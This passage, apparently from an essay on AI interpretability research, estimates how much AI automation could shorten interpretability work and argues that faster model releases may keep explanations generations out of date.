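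Automation is also likely to speed up some kinds of thinking more than others. In the formula's example, suppose that 70% of the 12 years of thinking is routine work that agents can do 100 times faster, while the other 30% still depends on people having ideas. The routine part would then take about a month and the rest 3.6 years, for a total of about 4.2 years including data collection. To make thinking five times faster overall, agents would have to take over at least 80% of it, no matter how fast they worked. In the cases described here, people chose what to study, designed the tools and decided what would count as success.

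One of Gao's readers thinks the ambitious approach could still work in time if AI takes over much of the labour. This reader counts an idea as promising if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", perhaps with a lot of help from AI. But AI can also help the people who build new models, and Amodei describes interpretability as being in a race with them. If automation cuts the time to explain a model from 30 months to six, but new models also arrive five times as often, each explanation will still be five generations out of date when it is finished.
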